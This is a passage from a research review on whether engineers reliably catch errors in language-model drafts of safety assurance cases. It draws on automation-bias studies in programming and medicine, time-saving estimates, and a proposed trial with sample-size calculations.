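*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found much the same. Models produced useful suggestions quickly, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and proposed weak safeguards. The reviewers recommend treating any risk score from a model as a suggestion for an expert to check. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that guides engineers through the analysis in stages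 and looks up safety knowledge along the way. On a small manufacturing example, it did better than an ordinary chatbot and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but it found a less complete set of hazards than experts working alone.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest that models are better at listing hazards than rating them because they are suited to the question "what can go wrong?" but may not reason reliably about severity or controllability. This fits the view of Viger's group that a false doubt does less harm than a false claim. A C1 rating is a claim that nearly every driver will cope with the hazard, and if that claim is false, the car goes on sale with too little protection.

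A team working on the cruise control could therefore reasonably ask a model for hazards and discard the bad ones, provided the team also searched for hazards itself. To choose between C1 and C3, the team would do better to trigger the fault on a simulated wet motorway and count how many ordinary drivers avoid the lorry.

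## Whether engineers catch a model's errors, and at what cost

Nearly every researcher in this dispute thinks an engineer should check the model's output. This is safe only if the engineer catches enough of the model's errors, and it saves money only if checking takes less time than drafting. Researchers have measured error detection and checking time in medicine and programming, but hardly at all in assurance.

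### Checking a draft is a different job

An engineer who writes the radar branch of the cruise-control case has to open the test report to find out which claims it can support. If a model drafts the branch, the report is already cited, and an engineer checking the draft can confirm within minutes that the report exists, that it concerns the right radar and that the draft quotes the right figure. These checks would not reveal that all the tests took place in dry weather.

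*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that look for security flaws, describes two kinds of error people make with an automated aid. They make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the aid didn't flag. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the same distinction to legal drafts. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but finding a precedent the draft leaves out means redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. The paper concludes that reviewing the output can't be enough, even in principle.

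An experienced engineer knows roughly what an assurance case for cruise control should cover and may, without repeating the hazard analysis, notice that it omits the hazard of another vehicle cutting in. But the engineer will mostly have common hazards in mind, which a model is least likely to leave out.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes both kinds of error more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may overlook signs of an error or assume the system's judgement is better than their own. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This is a concern for assurance, where checking one sentence can mean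 reading a long test report.

### Programmers who started from a model's review

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that counts how many planted errors safety engineers catch in a model's work. The closest substitute comes from programming. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 experienced programmers review short programs with planted flaws. Each review started from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that pointed out every planted flaw. The experimenters had written this third kind of review but presented it as machine-made. Each condition had 24 reviews.

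| | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Mean time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average, and the programmers who used them kept 89% of its comments. If these programmers had also searched as hard as those who worked from scratch, they should have found nearly 70% of the flaws, assuming that people and the model miss different things. They found 50%. In the earlier formula for the chance that a flaw survives, $q(1 - ra)$, this means their own miss rate $q$ rose from 50% to about 80%. The true rise was probably smaller, since flaws that are easy for a person are often easy for a model too. A rise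 still fits how the programmers worked, because they concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on.

The experiment was small, the programs were short, and GPT-4 is now very old. The differences in time were not statistically significant. The last column is the most relevant to current models because it shows what might happen with a much better model. The programmers accepted the complete list and so found nearly everything, but they still had to read each comment and check it against the code, and they saved no time.

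### Doctors who received wrong advice

Most of the other experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025. Its 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

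Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop there was about twice the 11.6-point difference between the groups. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether a model that is sometimes wrong is worse than no model.

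A run of good advice may make people less careful, including safety engineers who have just approved several good drafts from a model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

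Reviewing a draft resembles assurance work more than making a diagnosis does. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in what appears to be the same experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. It also cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. These results suggest that experts can notice some omissions in a draft but miss many.

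Not all the evidence suggests that people trust models too much. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors who had its help were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. But the trial can't show how many errors they would have caught, because nobody had planted any.

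People can also distrust a model without good reason. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a software vulnerability. Models had written both, but the experimenters then told participants that a person had written one. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that this was why. An engineer with the same prejudice would dismiss valid doubts about the cruise control because a model had raised them.

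Even where a model helps, the person may add little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors working with a model often did better than colleagues without one, but not reliably better than the model alone. One of these trials, by Everett and colleagues (2026), found this both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. These results suggest that adding an expert does not always add safety. They may not carry over to engineers, because the doctors mostly worked from written cases that the model could read as well as they could, whereas an engineer can also gather information the model lacks, for example by phoning the test track to ask about the weather.

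### Who should go first

Siddique's theory of AI assistance in hazard analysis compares four ways of dividing the work. The table shows the share of hazards each would find by Siddique's calculation, against 85% for one engineer alone.

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The model drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it. | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead engineer merges the results. | 88% |
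| Engineers do all the reasoning, and the model handles formatting and cross-references. | 84% |
| An engineer completes an analysis, then asks the model for gaps. | 90% |

These percentages come from assumed inputs, including a model that finds 65% of hazards and a manager who cuts the engineers' time by 40% once the model is drafting. The second row also benefits from having three engineers instead of one. In the paper's own formula, the result depends partly on how capable the model is, although Siddique says it depends entirely on how people use the tool. With a model that finds 90% of hazards, the first arrangement would find about 91%.

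The advice to let the engineer search first is better supported than the numbers are. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Tufano and colleagues also recommend showing programmers the automated review only after they have finished their own.

Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 physicians, who were given advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how accurate three other models judged the advice to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings. An assurance tool could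 show similar lights, but they would not help with D1 unless the other models had read the test report.

### Hours saved and hours added

Siddique mentions vendors and consultants who claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80%. Nobody seems to have published measurements from a real assurance project that would confirm or refute this. The nearest figures come from exercises such as the Trusta trial, in which a model more than halved the time people took to rebuild fragments of existing cases. Those participants were imitating a text, and nobody had to take responsibility for the result.

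A project at Idaho National Laboratory may produce better figures. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have a Microsoft tool draft the preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test facility for small experimental reactors. Nuclear safety analysts who did not work on the original will compare the draft with the version the US Department of Energy has already approved. They will score its accuracy and completeness, among other things, and record how long it took. Department staff will then conduct a mock review.

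The team hopes to cut both drafting and regulatory review by as much as 50%. As an example of how long review can take, they cite the US nuclear regulator's review of a reactor application from the company NuScale, which took more than 250,000 staff hours. But those hours were spent reading, and a tool that makes pages quicker to write could easily increase reading time. The plan also makes the tool's job easier than it would be on a new project, because the team will use the approved document, and the people who wrote it, to decide which sources the tool needs for each section. On a new reactor, somebody would have to choose the sources without that help, and the total hours should include that work.

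Figures from other professions show how much checking can cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyses GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5. If every draft were acceptable, the work would go

$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109} \approx 3.6$$

times faster. If experts had to redo 61% of the tasks from scratch, it would go only 1.12 times faster. OpenAI's announcement had mentioned a factor of roughly 100, which counts the model's time and leaves out the expert's.

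People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Lijo describes a study by the research group METR in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, and misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. In a follow-up late that year, the programmers who returned were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warns that the sample was skewed. Newer tools may well save time where the earlier ones added it. Even so, a safety team that says a model saves it a day a week needs timing data to support the claim.

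*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied an automated reviewer in industrial use. Code changes took longer to close after the reviewer was introduced, perhaps because programmers were fixing what it had found, and the study found no conclusive evidence of a saving. False alarms also take time. Investigating the specific but unconfirmed doubts about the collider and cruise-control cases could take 23 working days, by the earlier estimate.

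Lijo combines time and errors in a single figure, the cost of a missed error at which the tool stops being worth using:

$$\text{break-even cost} = \frac{\text{hours saved per case}}{\text{extra flaws missed per case}}.$$

One of Lijo's examples is an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 saved about seven minutes but were wrong 14 percentage points more often, so the saving was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes. If a model saved 200 hours on each assurance case but let one extra serious flaw through in every 20 cases, the saving would be worthwhile only if dealing with each flaw took less than 200 / 0.05, or 4,000 hours. That is roughly two years of one engineer's work, and a recall of the car would cost far more.

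A better model might not much reduce the share of drafts that go out with errors. Lijo considers a worker who checks a draft until another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. This worker would check for about 16 minutes if a fifth of drafts contained an error and for about four minutes if one in 50 did. About 0.85% of drafts would go out wrong in both cases, because the worker checks less when the model is better. This result is theoretical, and it assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error, which isn't true when the error is a fact missing from the file.

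Qualifying the tool, which means showing that it is fit for its use, also takes work. Siddique argues that current tool standards assume software that behaves the same way every time, and that companies should qualify the whole workflow, including how engineers use the output. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page of its software engineering handbook, makes assurance staff responsible for validating both the use of AI tools and their results. It also suggests measuring oversight by how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task. Those figures are easy to collect, but an engineer who overrides good suggestions and accepts bad ones could score well on both.

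### A trial that compares whole workflows

A Swedish study of breast screening shows how to measure a person and a program together. It compared radiologists who used AI with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan without AI. For each workflow, it measured cancers detected, false alarms and reading workload.

The study also counted cancers found between screenings, which show what each workflow had missed. Assurance has no equivalent measure because accidents are too rare and come too late, so experimenters would have to plant the flaws themselves.

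The missing trial would have four arms, with engineers randomly assigned to three of them. The engineers and the model would all receive the same assurance case and the evidence behind it.

| Arm | Reviewer | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | An engineer with the case and its evidence | How many flaws engineers find now |
| Checklist | An engineer who also has a checklist of common flaws and a set of argument patterns | Whether a cheap, fixed aid does as well as a model |
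| Assisted | An engineer who also has a current model | How well person and model do together |
| Model alone | The same model without an engineer | Whether the engineer adds anything |

The most important comparison is between the checklist and model-assisted arms. If engineers assisted by a model do better than unaided engineers but no better than those with a checklist, the company might be better off using the checklist.

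The cases should be unpublished, come from several industries, and include hazard analyses and test reports. Engineers who know each system would plant the flaws, and a second group would confirm that each was serious. In the cruise-control case, they could remove the wet-weather results from a test report, delete the cut-in from the hazard analysis, or change a controllability rating from C3 to C1. They could also plant a contradiction visible in the text, so that the study can compare the two kinds of flaw. They should leave some parts of each case unchanged to measure how often reviewers object to sound work.

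Real cases have faults of their own, so a reviewer may be right about something that nobody planted. A panel of experts would have to judge those comments without knowing which arm they came from. The other scores are simpler to collect:

- planted flaws found, out of those present;
- false alarms, as judged by the panel;
- hours, including the time spent learning the tool and following up its false alarms;
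- answers to questions about the system a month later, without the documents or the model.

The last score tests Bloomfield's idea of Type 1 struggle, the effort through which engineers come to understand their system. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well although they had learned the least. In the model-alone arm there would be nobody to question, which would be a problem if the company had to explain its case after an accident.

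Engineers in the assisted arm should search for errors before they see the model's comments. If a company intends to have the model review first, it needs a separate arm to test that order. The same materials could also test drafting. Experimenters would give each team the evidence, including the dry-weather test report, but not the argument, and check whether the finished case claimed that the radar works in wet weather. Together, these measurements would bear on several of Graydon and Lehman's 14 questions.

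### How many judgements it would take

Suppose unaided engineers find 50% of the planted flaws and assisted engineers find 65%. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\bigl[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. Putting in 0.65 and 0.50 gives

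$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2275 + 0.25)}{0.15^2} \approx 167,$$

or about 170. Each judgement is one engineer either finding or missing one planted flaw. A smaller improvement, from 50% to 55%, would take nearly 1,600 judgements per arm.

One engineer can supply several judgements, but they aren't independent, because a careful engineer tends to find more flaws of every kind. If each engineer makes $m$ judgements with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the total number of judgements has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With ten flaws per engineer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 320 judgements, or 32 engineers. The three arms with people therefore need 96 engineers, while the user study by Viger's group had eight. Flaws also differ in difficulty, so the experimenters would need to use a wide variety of flaws rather than give every engineer the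 same ten.

A different calculation applies if somebody wants to rely on a model's review without an engineer. An authority might then ask for proof that the model misses fewer than 1% of serious flaws. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a miss would be $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be below 5%:

$$0.99^n < 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.$$

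The model would have to find about 300 different planted flaws in a row, and repeated runs on the same flaw wouldn't count. One miss would raise the requirement to more than 470 trials. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% allowed, would still fail the 300-trial test almost four times out of five. No current result comes near this standard. The best system in Litvak's test missed 29 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

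### Secret cases, scarce experts and short-lived models

Companies keep assurance cases confidential because they contain design details and sometimes acknowledged weaknesses. A regulator or an industry body could run the trial on its own premises, with a model that sends no data outside, and publish only the scores. Publishing the cases would also spoil them as tests, since later models could learn the answers in training. Bloomfield suggests that a shared collection for evaluation could include synthetic cases generated by AI. Synthetic cases would be easy to share but would probably lack the odd details that make real cases difficult, and text written by one model might be unusually easy for another to interpret.

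Recruiting 96 safety engineers would be hard. Tufano and colleagues invited 82 programmers to do three fairly short reviews, and 32 completed at least one. If each safety engineer spent three days on the trial, it would take nearly 300 working days of expert time, not counting the work of planting and grading flaws. Fewer engineers would be needed if each worked in several arms, with a different case each time. But an engineer who has used the checklist will remember it when working unaided, so the unaided arm would have to come first.

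The model would probably be out of date by the time the results came out. The two trials of flawed advice to physicians were about a year apart, and the first used GPT-4o while the second used ChatGPT-5.1. The unaided and checklist results would stay current much longer, because engineers and checklists change slowly. If the organisers kept the cases secret, they could test each new model alone on them within days, and repeat the assisted arm only when a model did much better than the one before. The certification test is harder to keep up to date. At half a day to plant and verify each flaw, a set of 300 would take 150 working days to prepare, and a company that used the set to tune its workflow would need a new one for the next test.
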